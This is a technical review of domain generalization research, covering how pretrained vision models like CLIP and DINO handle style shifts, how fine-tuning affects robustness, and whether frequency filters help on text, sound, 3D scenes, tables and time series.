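|---|---|---|---|---|---|
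| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.9 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 87.0 | 95.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 90.9 | 96.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| DINOv2, small | 93.6 | 91.3 | 85.8 | 79.8 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2, base | 97.7 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 93.8 |
| DINOv2, large | 98.1 | 97.5 | 96.4 | 92.3 | 96.1 |
| DINOv3, small | 94.3 | 92.9 | 94.3 | 85.1 | 91.7 |
| DINOv3, base | 94.6 | 97.5 | 79.6 | 93.6 | 91.3 |
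| DINOv3, large | 94.0 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.2 | 95.4 |

Better pretrained features help far more than better training rules. In DomainBed, no training rule beat ordinary training by more than a point. On PACS, FACT reached 88.2% with a ResNet-50, whereas the largest CLIP model leaves almost no room for improvement. PromptStyler, a domain generalization method built on a large CLIP model, also scored near the maximum, at 98.6%.

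The DINO models' results on photographs are odd, because photographs are usually the easiest PACS domain, yet DINOv3's base model scored only 79.6% on them. Accuracy rose to 90.8% when Zhu and colleagues also gave the classifier a short description of the style, such as "a photo". In a linear classifier, a description shared by all the test images can only add a fixed amount to each class's score, although training with it can also change the other weights. The features were probably good enough to separate the classes, but the classifier, trained without photographs, scored some classes too high.

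DomainNet is harder, with 345 classes instead of seven. Son, Zhao and colleagues report zero-shot results for CLIP ViT-B/32 of 80.5% on photographs, 64.3% on clipart, 57.9% on sketches, 54.4% on paintings, 41.6% on infographics and 12.1% on doodles (*Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, 2025). CLIP is therefore still sensitive to style despite its web-scale training.

### Whether the models had already seen the styles

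The web is full of drawings, so a high score on sketches doesn't show that CLIP can recognise objects in a style it has never seen. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) discusses two studies from 2024 in which Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by removing images from CLIP's training data. One study took LAION-200M, a large set of captioned web images, and removed near-duplicates of images in test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy fell only slightly. The other study removed all non-natural images, such as drawings and paintings, and CLIP's performance under distribution shift dropped to about the level of models trained on ImageNet.

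These results are compatible if CLIP needs drawings in its training data, but not ones that closely match the test images. Removing near-duplicates leaves plenty of other drawings in the data. Some show the same kinds of object as the test images and some different ones, and these experiments don't establish which group matters.

### A controlled test of domain diversity

Kempf and colleagues separated these possibilities by training small CLIP models from scratch on mixtures they controlled. They started with ImageNet photographs captioned with their original titles, tags and descriptions, and added DomainNet's photographs. They then added images from DomainNet's other five domains, with captions such as "a sketch of a lion" or "an image of a lion". For each test domain, the mixtures had about the same number of training images, though the photograph-only mixture was slightly smaller.

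They set aside 15 of the 345 classes, including lion, banana, pizza and saxophone. Every mixture contained photographs of these classes. The test images all came from the test domain and showed only these 15 classes, but the model had to choose among all 345 names, so random guessing would be right 0.3% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Training images | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
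|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photographs, 330 classes of the test domain | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| All domains except the test domain | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| All domains, but only 330 classes of the test domain | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| All domains and all classes | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Training on the other domains raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, although the model had seen no DomainNet sketches. Accuracy also rose on clipart but not on paintings, perhaps because paintings already resemble photographs. Adding clipart and paintings helped most with sketches, and adding sketches helped most with clipart, but infographics and doodles helped little or slightly reduced accuracy. Varied training data therefore helps mainly when some of it resembles the new style.

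The last row shows the model's score when its training included the 15 classes in the test style. For both sketches and clipart, training on the other domains as well as photographs closed a little over two fifths of the gap between the photographs-only score and this one. Kempf and colleagues then added the missing images in steps to see how many would close the rest. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added and reached its maximum only when they had added them all. For doodles, the first few examples helped most.

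More variety can even lower performance when suitable examples are available. Training on photographs and sketches of all 345 classes, with no other domains, gave 50.3% on sketches, six points more than training on the mixture with every domain. The datasets were the same size, so leaving out the other domains presumably made room for more sketches.

The original photographs also came from a fairly uniform collection. When the team replaced them with CC12M, a set of about 10 million captioned web images, the model scored 48.3% on sketches before the team added any drawings from DomainNet. Adding the other domains raised this to only 51.2%. The smaller gain is unsurprising because CC12M already contains many sketches and clipart images.

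### Why partial exposure can be worse than none

Surprisingly, adding sketches of 330 classes to a training mixture that already contained all the other domains did not help a model recognise sketches of the other 15 classes. Accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%, a small difference relative to the variation between runs. There was a slight gain for clipart and paintings, but accuracy for doodles fell from 4.8% to 1.7%, and there was no general benefit.

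Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model learns a shortcut. If every sketch in training belongs to one of 330 classes, the model can treat sketch style as evidence for those classes and against the other 15. Suppose it has seen sketches of dogs but not of lions, and is then shown a sketch of a lion. The shape might score 0.30 for "lion" and 0.27 for "dog", while the pencil lines add 0.05 to "dog" and nothing to "lion". The model then answers "dog", although the shape alone favors "lion".

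The team tested the shortcut explanation by replacing the DomainNet sketches with ImageNet-Sketch drawings of classes that weren't among the 345 possible answers. The model could learn from these drawings what sketches look like without learning to favour any of the answers. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, well above the 30.1% without any sketches. The new drawings came from another source and covered different classes, which could account for part of the gain. But accuracy also mostly rose when the team mixed both kinds of sketches and gradually removed the classes that were possible answers, which supports the explanation.

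Users can choose class names after a model is trained, so nobody can exclude all the competing classes in advance. The problem is probably milder in web data, which contains drawings of many things. With CC12M as the base, partial exposure to sketches gave 51.7%, about the same as no exposure to DomainNet's sketches.

The failure is more extreme for doodles. The model trained on all domains classified 50.7% of doodles correctly when it had seen doodles of the class, but only 1.7% when it hadn't. Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, because a caption such as "a doodle of a pizza" tends to make CLIP represent doodles differently from other images. Using only neutral captions brought the final features of doodles closer to those of other domains, but accuracy on the unseen classes was only 0.7%.

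The team then compared the layers before the final one. For each class, they found the neurons that contributed most to the answer and the connections between them. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the similarity between domains averaged 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other domains. The network therefore seems to process doodles somewhat separately, which would explain why learning to recognise a photographed pizza doesn't help with a doodled one. But the difference is modest, and the team didn't test whether making domains share these connections would improve accuracy. Doodles may simply look so different from other images that the network has few features that are useful for both.

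### Separating data, language and model size

According to Kempf and colleagues, Fang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the kind of training data explains most of CLIP's robustness, and that language, the amount of data and the contrastive loss play minor roles.

To test the role of language, Kempf and colleagues trained ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers on the same mixtures, with class labels in place of captions. These classifiers also became more robust as the number of domains grew. With the test domain left out of training, they scored 27.4% on sketches, slightly below CLIP's 30.1%, but they beat CLIP on the other four domains, including doodles (10.1% against 4.8%). These accuracies don't fit the paper's statement that CLIP consistently performs better. After partial exposure, CLIP scored higher on sketches (28.1% against 22.2%), which suggests that captions made it less prone to the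 shortcut. However, the drawings had only template captions, so the experiment shows little about what richer descriptions could add.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, the October 2026 study whose networks relied more on shape, isolates language better because it keeps the images fixed. Its more successful method, explicit guidance, passes a description of each class through a frozen language model. The training loss for a batch of N images is

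L = L_class + (λ/N²)·‖S_image − S_text‖²,

where S_image contains the similarity between every two images' features and S_text the similarity between their class descriptions. If the descriptions of two animals have a similarity of 0.8 but the images' features have a similarity of only 0.3, that pair adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the sum. The network therefore learns which classes are related as well as which label is correct. The other method, implicit guidance, inserts a frozen block of a language model between the image encoder and the classifier.

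For networks trained on TinyImageNet, explicit guidance raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 10.6% to 15.0%, and implicit guidance raised it to 12.1%. But explicit guidance also raised accuracy on ordinary TinyImageNet images from 58.7% to 65.6%, so much of the gain on ImageNet-R may come from a better classifier overall. Part of the gain may not depend on language. Two images of the same class share a description, so the loss pulls their features together, much as the contrastive loss of Ranabhat and colleagues does without text. An accuracy of 15% is also far below CLIP's, so language guidance without varied images doesn't reproduce CLIP's robustness.

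The DINO results on PACS are further evidence that captions aren't essential. DINOv3's base and large models beat CLIP's B/16 and L/14 models on sketches by 2.7 and 0.8 points. CLIP had higher averages, but the two families learned from different images, so these comparisons can't show how much language contributes.

Model size matters too. CLIP's accuracy on PACS sketches rose from 90.9% with ViT-B/16 to 95.4% with ViT-L/14, although the larger model also uses slightly smaller image patches. Going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16, which mainly reduces patch size, added 3.9 points. With little data, the type of network can matter even more. In one set of Kempf and colleagues' experiments with the test domain left out of training, CLIP scored 31.8% on sketches with a ResNet-50 but only 8.2% with a small vision transformer. A transformer's success at web scale therefore doesn't make it the better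 choice for a small dataset.

### How fine-tuning can lose robustness

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. If that dataset contains only photographs, an update that improves accuracy on them can damage features the model uses for drawings, and no training example will correct the damage.

Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets. Fine-tuning helped less on datasets that were less like ImageNet (correlation −0.76), and it made CLIP worse on the least similar ones. Their measure of similarity combined the images with the class names. The correlation was −0.61 for the class names alone and only −0.10 for the images alone, so unfamiliar classes may have contributed more to the poor results than unfamiliar styles did.

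CLIP has probably seen images like those in many of these datasets, so the team also tried to make it forget some styles before fine-tuning. They trained the encoder to make DomainNet images indistinguishable from random noise, while continuing to train it on 595,000 captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet sketches and from 12.1% to 0.3% on doodles. The forgetting was incomplete, and it was not limited to style, since accuracy on DomainNet photographs also fell, from 80.5% to 73.3%.

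The fine-tuning method CLIP-DCA gives the image encoder a second output for style. An image generator produced eight pictures in each of 512 styles generated by a language model, and the style output learns to match descriptions of these pictures. A penalty discourages correlations between the style output and the classification output, so the encoder can keep information about style without using it to choose the label. However, the penalty covers only matching positions in the two vectors, so style information could remain at other positions in the classification output.

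A simpler remedy is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning, as Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2022 under the name Wise-FT:

w = (1 − α)·w_old + α·w_new.

With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning changed from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4 after averaging. The averaged network usually still works because fine-tuning starts from the old weights and tends to stay near them. It keeps some of the old network's abilities and some of what fine-tuning added.

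The table gives accuracy in percent after the forgetting step. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because they mislead classifiers.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of 33 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 48.8 | 30.7 | 52.7 | 18.2 | 45.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.8 | 34.7 | 52.6 | 15.0 | 43.6 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 70.0 | 33.2 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 42.5 |
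| Weight averaging | 72.9 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 9.4 | – |
| CLIP-DCA | 75.3 | 40.3 | 60.3 | 22.3 | 48.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with captioned images | 70.6 | 38.5 | 57.5 | 17.6 | 49.0 |
| CLIP-DCA, with captioned images | 75.1 | 42.2 | 62.2 | 22.9 | 52.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning added 21 points on ImageNet but only four on sketches and none on other renditions, and it lowered the average over the 33 datasets. CLIP-DCA did better on every measure. Domain-adversarial training gave a slightly lower average than ordinary fine-tuning. In a test of CLIP-DCA's parts with captioned images included, learning the style descriptions alone raised the average from 49.0% to 49.1%. Adding the penalty raised it to 50.8%, so most of the benefit required separating style from classification.

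Weight averaging beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5.3 points on ImageNet-Sketch but trailed it by 9.6 points on ImageNet-R and 5.6 on ImageNet-A. Those losses may come partly from a difference in classifiers, since the weight-averaged version used a new linear classifier in place of CLIP's class names. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A have only 200 classes each, so if that classifier still chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it had a harder task. This problem wouldn't arise on ImageNet-Sketch, which has all 1,000 classes.

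Adding varied data to ordinary fine-tuning worked about as well as CLIP-DCA. When Son and colleagues added the 595,000 captioned images, the average rose from 43.6% to 49.0%, slightly higher than CLIP-DCA achieved without them. When the team fine-tuned the original CLIP, without the forgetting step, methods that trained only a small number of parameters did best on the datasets least like ImageNet. On those datasets, CLIP-DCA still did worse than CLIP with no fine-tuning.

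## Filters and augmentations on text, sound, 3D and tables

Distribution shifts also affect data other than images. A text classifier trained on film reviews may have to classify reviews of kitchen appliances, and a sound classifier may receive recordings from an unfamiliar microphone. Some remedies developed for images, such as domain-adversarial training, need only a neural network and data from several domains, so researchers can try them on almost any kind of data. Frequency filters have further requirements, so they suit fewer kinds of data.

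### What a frequency filter needs

A frequency filter compares each value with its neighbours, so it makes sense only along an axis where the values have a fixed order and neighbours are related. Shuffling the values is a quick test of this. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph destroys the picture, but shuffling the columns of a spreadsheet along with their headings loses no information.

| Data | Axis | What neighbours usually share |
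|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Height and width | A surface |
| Image patches in a transformer | Position in a list, row by row | A surface, except where one row ends and the next begins |
| Text | Order of the tokens (words or pieces of words) | A phrase, a sentence and a topic |
| Spectrogram of a sound | Time and pitch | The same sound a moment later, or a similar pitch |
| 3D scene | Distance along a line of sight | The same object or the same empty space |
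| Time series | Time | Similar conditions |
| Table | None | Nothing in particular |

Short filters are an imperfect fit for lists of image patches. ViT-B/32 cuts a standard picture into seven rows of seven patches and lists them row by row. The last patch of one row comes just before the first patch of the next, although they lie at opposite edges of the picture. Vertical neighbours are seven places apart, so a short filter along the list never compares them.

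In a table, the filter's output has no stable meaning. Suppose a patient's row lists an age of 54, an income of 38 (in thousands) and a body mass index of 31. A high-pass filter with a window of three subtracts the mean of these values, 41, from the income and replaces it with −3. Moving the income column elsewhere in the table, or measuring income in dollars, would give a different number for the same patient. A table whose columns repeat one measurement over time, such as monthly sales, is an exception because it is a time series.

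Lee and colleagues claim that their Deep Edge Filter, which subtracts a local average from a network's features, improves performance on any kind of data. They tested it on images, text, 3D scenes and sound, but not on tables. The four kinds they tested all have an axis along which a local average can be taken.

### The Deep Edge Filter on text

For text, Lee and colleagues trained a network from scratch on each task, using the architecture of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. The filter had a window of three tokens and sat in the later part of the 12-layer network. The table gives accuracy in percent on three tasks from GLUE, a standard set of English language tests.

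| | No filter | Filter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is this sentence from a film review positive? | 79.36 | 80.85 | 1.49 |
| QNLI: does this text answer the question? | 62.40 | 63.30 | 0.90 |
| QQP: do these two questions mean the same? | 83.42 | 83.46 | 0.04 |

The gain on QQP is negligible. On SST-2, the accuracies correspond to 705 of the 872 validation sentences classified correctly with the filter and 692 without it, a difference of 13 sentences. Five unfiltered runs with different random seeds averaged 79.89%, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. The unfiltered run in the table therefore scored slightly below average, and the filtered network beat the average by 0.96 points, a little under two standard deviations.

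The results for other settings are stronger evidence than this one comparison. Lee and colleagues tried nine combinations of layer and window on SST-2, and the change in accuracy ranged from about zero to +3.6 points. Measured against the five-run average, eight of the nine filtered networks were still more accurate, and the average gain over all nine was 0.7 points. Replacing the mean with a median or a Gaussian also gave small gains. Filtering therefore probably gives a small benefit on SST-2. QNLI and QQP have no repeated runs, so it's unclear whether the 0.90-point difference on QNLI exceeds chance variation.

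The training and test examples of each task come from the same source, so none of these tests involves a distribution shift. The gains show that the classifier improved slightly, but not whether it handles unfamiliar text better. A test of robustness would involve training the network on film reviews and testing it on reviews of something else. The network was also weak compared with pretrained models of the same architecture, which score above 90% on both SST-2 and QNLI. Lee and colleagues didn't test large language models because the filter requires training from scratch and they lacked the computing power.

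### Slow and fast variation in text

Lee and colleagues argue that the filter improves results on SST-2 because it removes details of plot and cast, which are noise, and keeps emotional expressions, which are the signal. This explanation assumes that sentiment varies quickly from token to token and that the noise varies slowly. Two earlier studies measured what information each frequency carries in text, and their results support only part of this assumption.

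Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, followed one feature at a time across the tokens of a text. They split the resulting row of numbers into waves with the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only real numbers. For N tokens with values x₀ to x_N−1, the coefficient of wave k is

f(k) = Σ xₙ·cos(πk(n + ½)/N), summed over n = 0 to N − 1.

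For k = 0, the cosine is always 1, so f(0) is the sum of the values, or N times their average. Each step up in k adds half a cycle over the length of the text.

Suppose a feature represents the topic and equals 3 on every token of a text about space travel. With four tokens, f(0) is 12 and the other coefficients are zero. The Deep Edge Filter subtracts the local average, 3, and leaves 0 on every token. If the feature equals 5 on every token of a text about cars, the filter also leaves 0 there, so later layers can't use the feature to tell the two texts apart. A low-pass filter would leave the 3s and 5s unchanged.

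A feature that marks nouns, by contrast, has the values (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) for "The cat chased a mouse.", counting the full stop as a sixth token. A high-pass filter with a window of three changes these to roughly (−0.7, 0.7, −0.3, −0.3, 0.7, −0.7), where only the two nouns are still positive. The filter therefore keeps information about individual words and removes whatever is constant throughout the text, which helps if the topic is a distraction but is harmful if the topic is the answer.

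Tamkin and colleagues split the features of a pretrained BERT into five frequency bands. They kept one band at a time and trained a simple classifier on each token's filtered features. Of the five, the highest-frequency band was best for identifying parts of speech, such as noun or past-tense verb, but the unfiltered features were better than any band. A middle band was best for classifying utterances in a conversation, for example as an apology. The lowest-frequency band was best for identifying a text's topic, and much better than the unfiltered features.

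The paper's labels for these bands are off by a factor of four. By the formula, wave k has a period of 2N/k tokens in a text of N tokens, so the fastest band in a 512-token text covers periods of about two to eight tokens. Tamkin and colleagues list it as one to two, but a wave needs at least two tokens to rise and fall. The error affects which band to call "sentence" or "paragraph", but not the measured accuracies.

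In *Spectral Probing*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) replaced the five bands with a learned weight between 0 and 1 for each frequency, much like the learned filter that Lin and colleagues used on images. Accuracy at predicting the topics of newsgroup posts was 41.3% with unfiltered features, 71.2% with only the slowest band and 72.1% with the learned filter. They then trained filters for seven tasks in six languages, using a multilingual BERT. The table gives average accuracy in percent for six of the tasks.

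| | Unfiltered | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| Question answering | 62.9 | 67.1 |
| Sentiment | 57.4 | 64.3 |
| Topic | 27.1 | 37.2 |
| Inference between sentences | 44.1 | 56.3 |

For the last four tasks, the learned filters kept mainly low frequencies. The filters for sentiment and topic were almost identical. The Deep Edge Filter, which keeps mainly high frequencies, still seems to help a little on SST-2, a sentiment task.

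The way these classifiers worked helps reconcile the two results. They had to judge a whole text from the features of a single token, and a low-pass filter mixes information from the other tokens into each one. A classifier that already averaged over all the tokens would probably gain less from the filter. So the experiments show that slow variation across tokens contains information about sentiment and topic, but they are weaker evidence that fast variation is harmful.

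As with images, a network can also adapt to the filter during training. BERT-style classifiers, like ViT-B/32, usually classify from a class token at the start. If a sentiment feature is 3 on that token and 0 on the first word, a filter that subtracts the average over a window of three tokens, with mirrored ends, reduces the 3 to 3 − (0 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2, so most of the feature remains. The pretrained BERT in the spectral studies could not adapt this way because its weights were frozen.

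Tamkin and colleagues also used filters during training. Their prism layer divides BERT's final features into five groups and keeps a different band in each, so no band is discarded altogether. They trained this model further to predict missing words and compared it with a BERT given the same extra training. The prism layer raised accuracy from 32.2% to 51.0% on topics and from 47.1% to 54.0% on utterances, but lowered it from 95.9% to 94.4% on parts of speech. By itself, the group with the slowest band reached 45.1% on topics and 16.8% on parts of speech. The group with the fastest band reached 5.3% on topics, about what guessing among 20 topics would give, and 84.1% on parts of speech.

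This is strong evidence against a general rule that low feature frequencies hold only domain bias. What counts as bias depends on the task, and a text classifier may need the slow variation. But none of these experiments tested the models on text from a new domain, so they don't show that either kind of filter makes a language model more or less robust.

A recent preprint applies a milder high-pass filter to the attention mechanism of language models. Maitra (2026), in *Momentum Attention*, adds to each token's queries and keys, the vectors that determine which tokens attend to which, a multiple γ of their change since the previous token:

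q̂ₜ = qₜ + γ(qₜ − qₜ₋₁).

With γ = 0.5, the row (3, 3, 3, 5, 3) becomes (3, 3, 3, 6, 2). A constant topic feature stays at 3 and only the changes grow, whereas the Deep Edge Filter would remove the constant part. A one-layer model scored 83.4% on recalling paired items with this addition and 1.2% without it. This result comes from one artificial task, which tests how the model finds earlier patterns in its input, not how robust it is to new kinds of text.

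### 3D scenes from a few pictures

Ruan and colleagues rendered new views with neural radiance fields. These draw each pixel by sampling points along a line of sight and adding up their colours, with weights that depend on the points' densities. Lee and colleagues ran their filter along these samples, just before the network computes the density. They trained on eight pictures of each object and tested on other views.

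The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, 10·log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error of pixel values between 0 and 1. Higher values are better.

| | Chair | Drums | Ficus | Lego | Microphone | Ship | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 25.20 | 17.12 | 22.33 | 24.58 | 27.64 | 20.80 | 22.95 |
| Filter | 26.08 | 17.31 | 22.12 | 24.53 | 28.17 | 22.19 | 23.39 |

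The average gain of 0.44 decibels means the error fell by about 10%. The ship scene accounts for half of this gain, and two of the six scenes got slightly worse. A measure of how different the pictures look to people improved by 11%, and the filter reduced the faint stray patches that often float around objects when there are few training pictures. The results leave out two of the eight scenes in the standard version of this dataset. Lee and colleagues don't report how much the 3D results vary between runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

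Still, this test is closer to the claim than the text tasks are, because the network has to render views it wasn't trained on. A high-pass filter could also plausibly help here, because the pixel for an opaque object depends on where the line of sight first meets its surface, and the density changes abruptly there.

Unlike its image version, the filter can make a feature depend on the viewpoint. The density at a point should be the same from every camera, but the filtered value depends on the point's neighbours along one particular line of sight. Suppose a feature is 6 inside a tabletop and 0 in the air. For a point just inside the surface, a line running through the wood has neighbours of 6 and 6, so a window of three averages 6 and the filtered value is 6 − 6 = 0. A line coming from above has neighbours of 0 and 6, so the average is 4 and the filtered value is 6 − 4 = 2. The damage may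 be limited because the team filtered only the coarse network, which in the standard method guides where a second, finer network takes its samples.

### The Deep Edge Filter on sound

A spectrogram is a picture of a sound, with time running from left to right, pitch from bottom to top, and brightness showing how strong each pitch is at each moment. The Deep Edge Filter, a high-pass filter, removes whatever varies slowly across a map computed from the spectrogram, at any pitch. The frequencies it removes are different from the sound frequencies on the spectrogram's vertical axis, so it doesn't delete bass notes.

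Lee and colleagues tested the filter on UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises in ten classes, such as car horns and barking dogs. They report that it raised the accuracy of a small convolutional network from 77.42% to 81.72%. Five runs without the filter averaged 76.99%, with a standard deviation of 0.98 points, so a 4.3-point gain would be well beyond the usual variation between runs.

The paper's own comparison of settings casts doubt on the +4.3 figure. Across nine combinations of layer and window, the change ranged from −2.0 to +3.6 points and averaged about +0.4, with no clear trend, as the team acknowledges. According to the appendix, the main experiment used a window of seven after the third layer, but the entry that seems to match this setting shows a gain of 0.6, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues also state in their submission checklist that they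 couldn't repeat their experiments because doing so would take too much computing, so the filtered results apparently come from single runs. The nine settings show no reliable gain on sound, but they don't show that the filter is harmful either.

### Why pitch isn't just another direction in a picture

Moving a chair sideways or upwards in a photograph does not change what it is. In a spectrogram, moving a sound to the right only makes it happen later, but moving it upwards raises its pitch and can turn a rumble into a whistle. An ordinary convolution treats the two directions alike, and so do methods such as MixStyle, which summarise each feature map by one mean and one standard deviation over all its positions.

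This matters when the recording device changes. A microphone amplifies some pitches and weakens others. Spectrograms usually show strength on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, so to a first approximation the microphone adds a fixed amount to each row (pitch band). For example, a recording of two bands over four moments might have the values (2, 4, 2, 4) in the low band and (1, 1, 3, 3) in the high one. Another microphone might add 1 to the low band and subtract 1 from the high one, giving (3, 5, 3, 5) and (0, 0, 2, 2).

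The mean over the whole spectrogram is 2.5 for both microphones, so subtracting it doesn't remove the difference between them. Subtracting each band's own mean gives (−1, 1, −1, 1) in one band and (−1, −1, 1, 1) in the other for both microphones. This removes the device's effect, but it also removes the information that the original sound was stronger in the low band, which might have helped to identify a passing train. *Domain Generalization on Efficient Acoustic Scene Classification using Residual Normalization* (2021) proposed this kind of normalization by pitch band and warned that using it directly can discard information about the class.

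In *Domain Generalization with Relaxed Instance Frequency-wise Normalization for Multi-device Acoustic Scene Classification*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained small classifiers to identify the domain (for sound, the recording device) from the means and standard deviations of a network's features. For PACS images, the statistics of each feature map revealed the most about the domain. For sound, the statistics of each frequency band revealed at least as much about the device as those of each feature map. The frequency-band statistics also revealed a lot about the class.

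Their method therefore normalizes only partially. It computes

RFN(x) = λ·LN(x) + (1 − λ)·IFN(x),

where IFN normalizes each pitch band separately, LN normalizes all the bands together, and λ is 0.5 by default. LN keeps the differences in strength between bands, so the blend weakens them without removing them.

The test used ten-second recordings of ten kinds of place, such as airports and shopping malls, from European cities. Training recordings came from three real and three simulated devices, and the new devices were three more simulated ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

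| | Known devices | New devices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 72.3 | 62.0 |
| MixStyle, by feature map | 70.5 | 57.6 |
| MixStyle, by pitch band | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| Normalization by pitch band (IFN) | 72.6 | 69.4 |
| Partial normalization (RFN) | 75.4 | 70.8 |

When applied to sound, the image version of MixStyle reduced accuracy on new devices by 4.4 points, while the same method applied to pitch bands raised it by 5.7. Mixing statistics still helped, but the statistics had to describe what differs between domains.

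Simulated devices may favour the method if the simulation mostly changes the strength of each band. Kim and colleagues also withheld two of the real devices from training. On these, partial normalization raised accuracy from 41.4% to 49.2% and from 54.2% to 62.0%. The gains are substantial, but accuracy on the first device was still well below the 70.8% that the ordinary network reached when its training included recordings from that device.

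The benefit was smaller for other shifts in sound. For recognizing spoken commands from new speakers, partial normalization raised accuracy from 86.9% to 87.8% with 200 training speakers and from 92.3% to 92.4% with 1,000. Fully normalizing the bands lowered it to 85.3% and 90.9%. Speakers differ in more than the strength of each pitch, and the average strengths may help to distinguish the words. For deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, partial normalization lowered the overall error rate from 14.5% to 13.4%, but slightly raised the error on film dialogue, which was absent from training.

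These results suggest that a better test of the Deep Edge Filter on sound would apply it to the spectrogram and compare performance across recording devices. If a microphone's effect changes gradually with frequency, subtracting a local average from the spectrogram should remove most of it. Lee and colleagues didn't compare devices, and they filtered features inside the network, where the microphone's effect is no longer a simple addition.

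### Image methods on tables

The columns of a table usually contain already extracted features, such as a patient's age or number of earlier hospital visits. Tables have no texture or viewpoint, so style transfer and multi-view training have no obvious counterpart. Methods that work on a network's features or loss have fewer requirements. Domain-adversarial training and invariant risk minimization need several training domains, such as hospitals or regions, but they don't need data with an ordered axis.

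Mixup creates new training examples by averaging two existing ones and their labels, but the results can be impossible. Averaging the ages of two patients who are 30 and 50 gives a plausible age of 40, but averaging an emergency admission with a planned one gives an admission that is half of each, which no real patient has.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 binary classification tasks. For each task, they trained models on some groups of people or institutions and tested them on others. The domain generalization methods included domain-adversarial training, invariant risk minimization, a form of mixup and two methods that match feature statistics between domains. These methods could be used on the ten tasks with at least two training domains.

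The drop in accuracy varied widely between shifts. The best ordinary model, a tuned set of decision trees, lost 34.5 points when predicting students' answers at new schools, 5.9 points when predicting readmission for hospital patients admitted by a different route, and 1.3 points when predicting income in a new region.

On tables, no robustness method consistently beat the ordinary methods. This resembles DomainBed's result for images, but the ordinary methods were harder to beat here. Decision trees are among the best methods for tables even without a shift, and penalties on learned features don't apply to them. A robustness method built on a neural network therefore has to make up for any advantage the trees already have.

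Some robustness methods narrowed the gap between the original domain and the new one but lowered accuracy in the original domain. As with effective robustness, a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean fewer errors in the new domain.

The kind of shift may also explain why these methods had so little success. Most image tests change how objects look, but the classes can still occur in the same proportions. In the tables, the proportion of positive answers often changed, as when diabetes is more common in one group of people than in another. Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy on the original domain and the change in these proportions together accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new domain. Aligning the domains' features can do harm when these proportions change, but methods designed for such changes didn't remove the problem either.

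TableShift is good evidence that penalties and mixup don't reliably help on tables. The 19 methods it tested didn't include frequency filters or amplitude mixing, but there is little reason to expect either to work, since a table's columns have no natural order.

### Time series

Filters are more promising for time series because time provides a real axis. If a heart rate sensor always reads five beats per minute too high, a high-pass filter would remove that constant error. But the filter would also make steady rates of 70 and 110 beats per minute look the same, and the higher rate could be the symptom a doctor is looking for.

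Even medical data recorded over time may lose its order before it reaches a classifier, because a table often reduces hours of measurements to a few averages and counts. Tamkin and colleagues suggested time series as a future use of their spectral filters but didn't test them, and Lee and colleagues didn't include them among their four kinds of data. It is therefore unclear whether the Deep Edge Filter would help with a new sensor or hospital. That probably depends on whether the steady level comes from the equipment or the patient.
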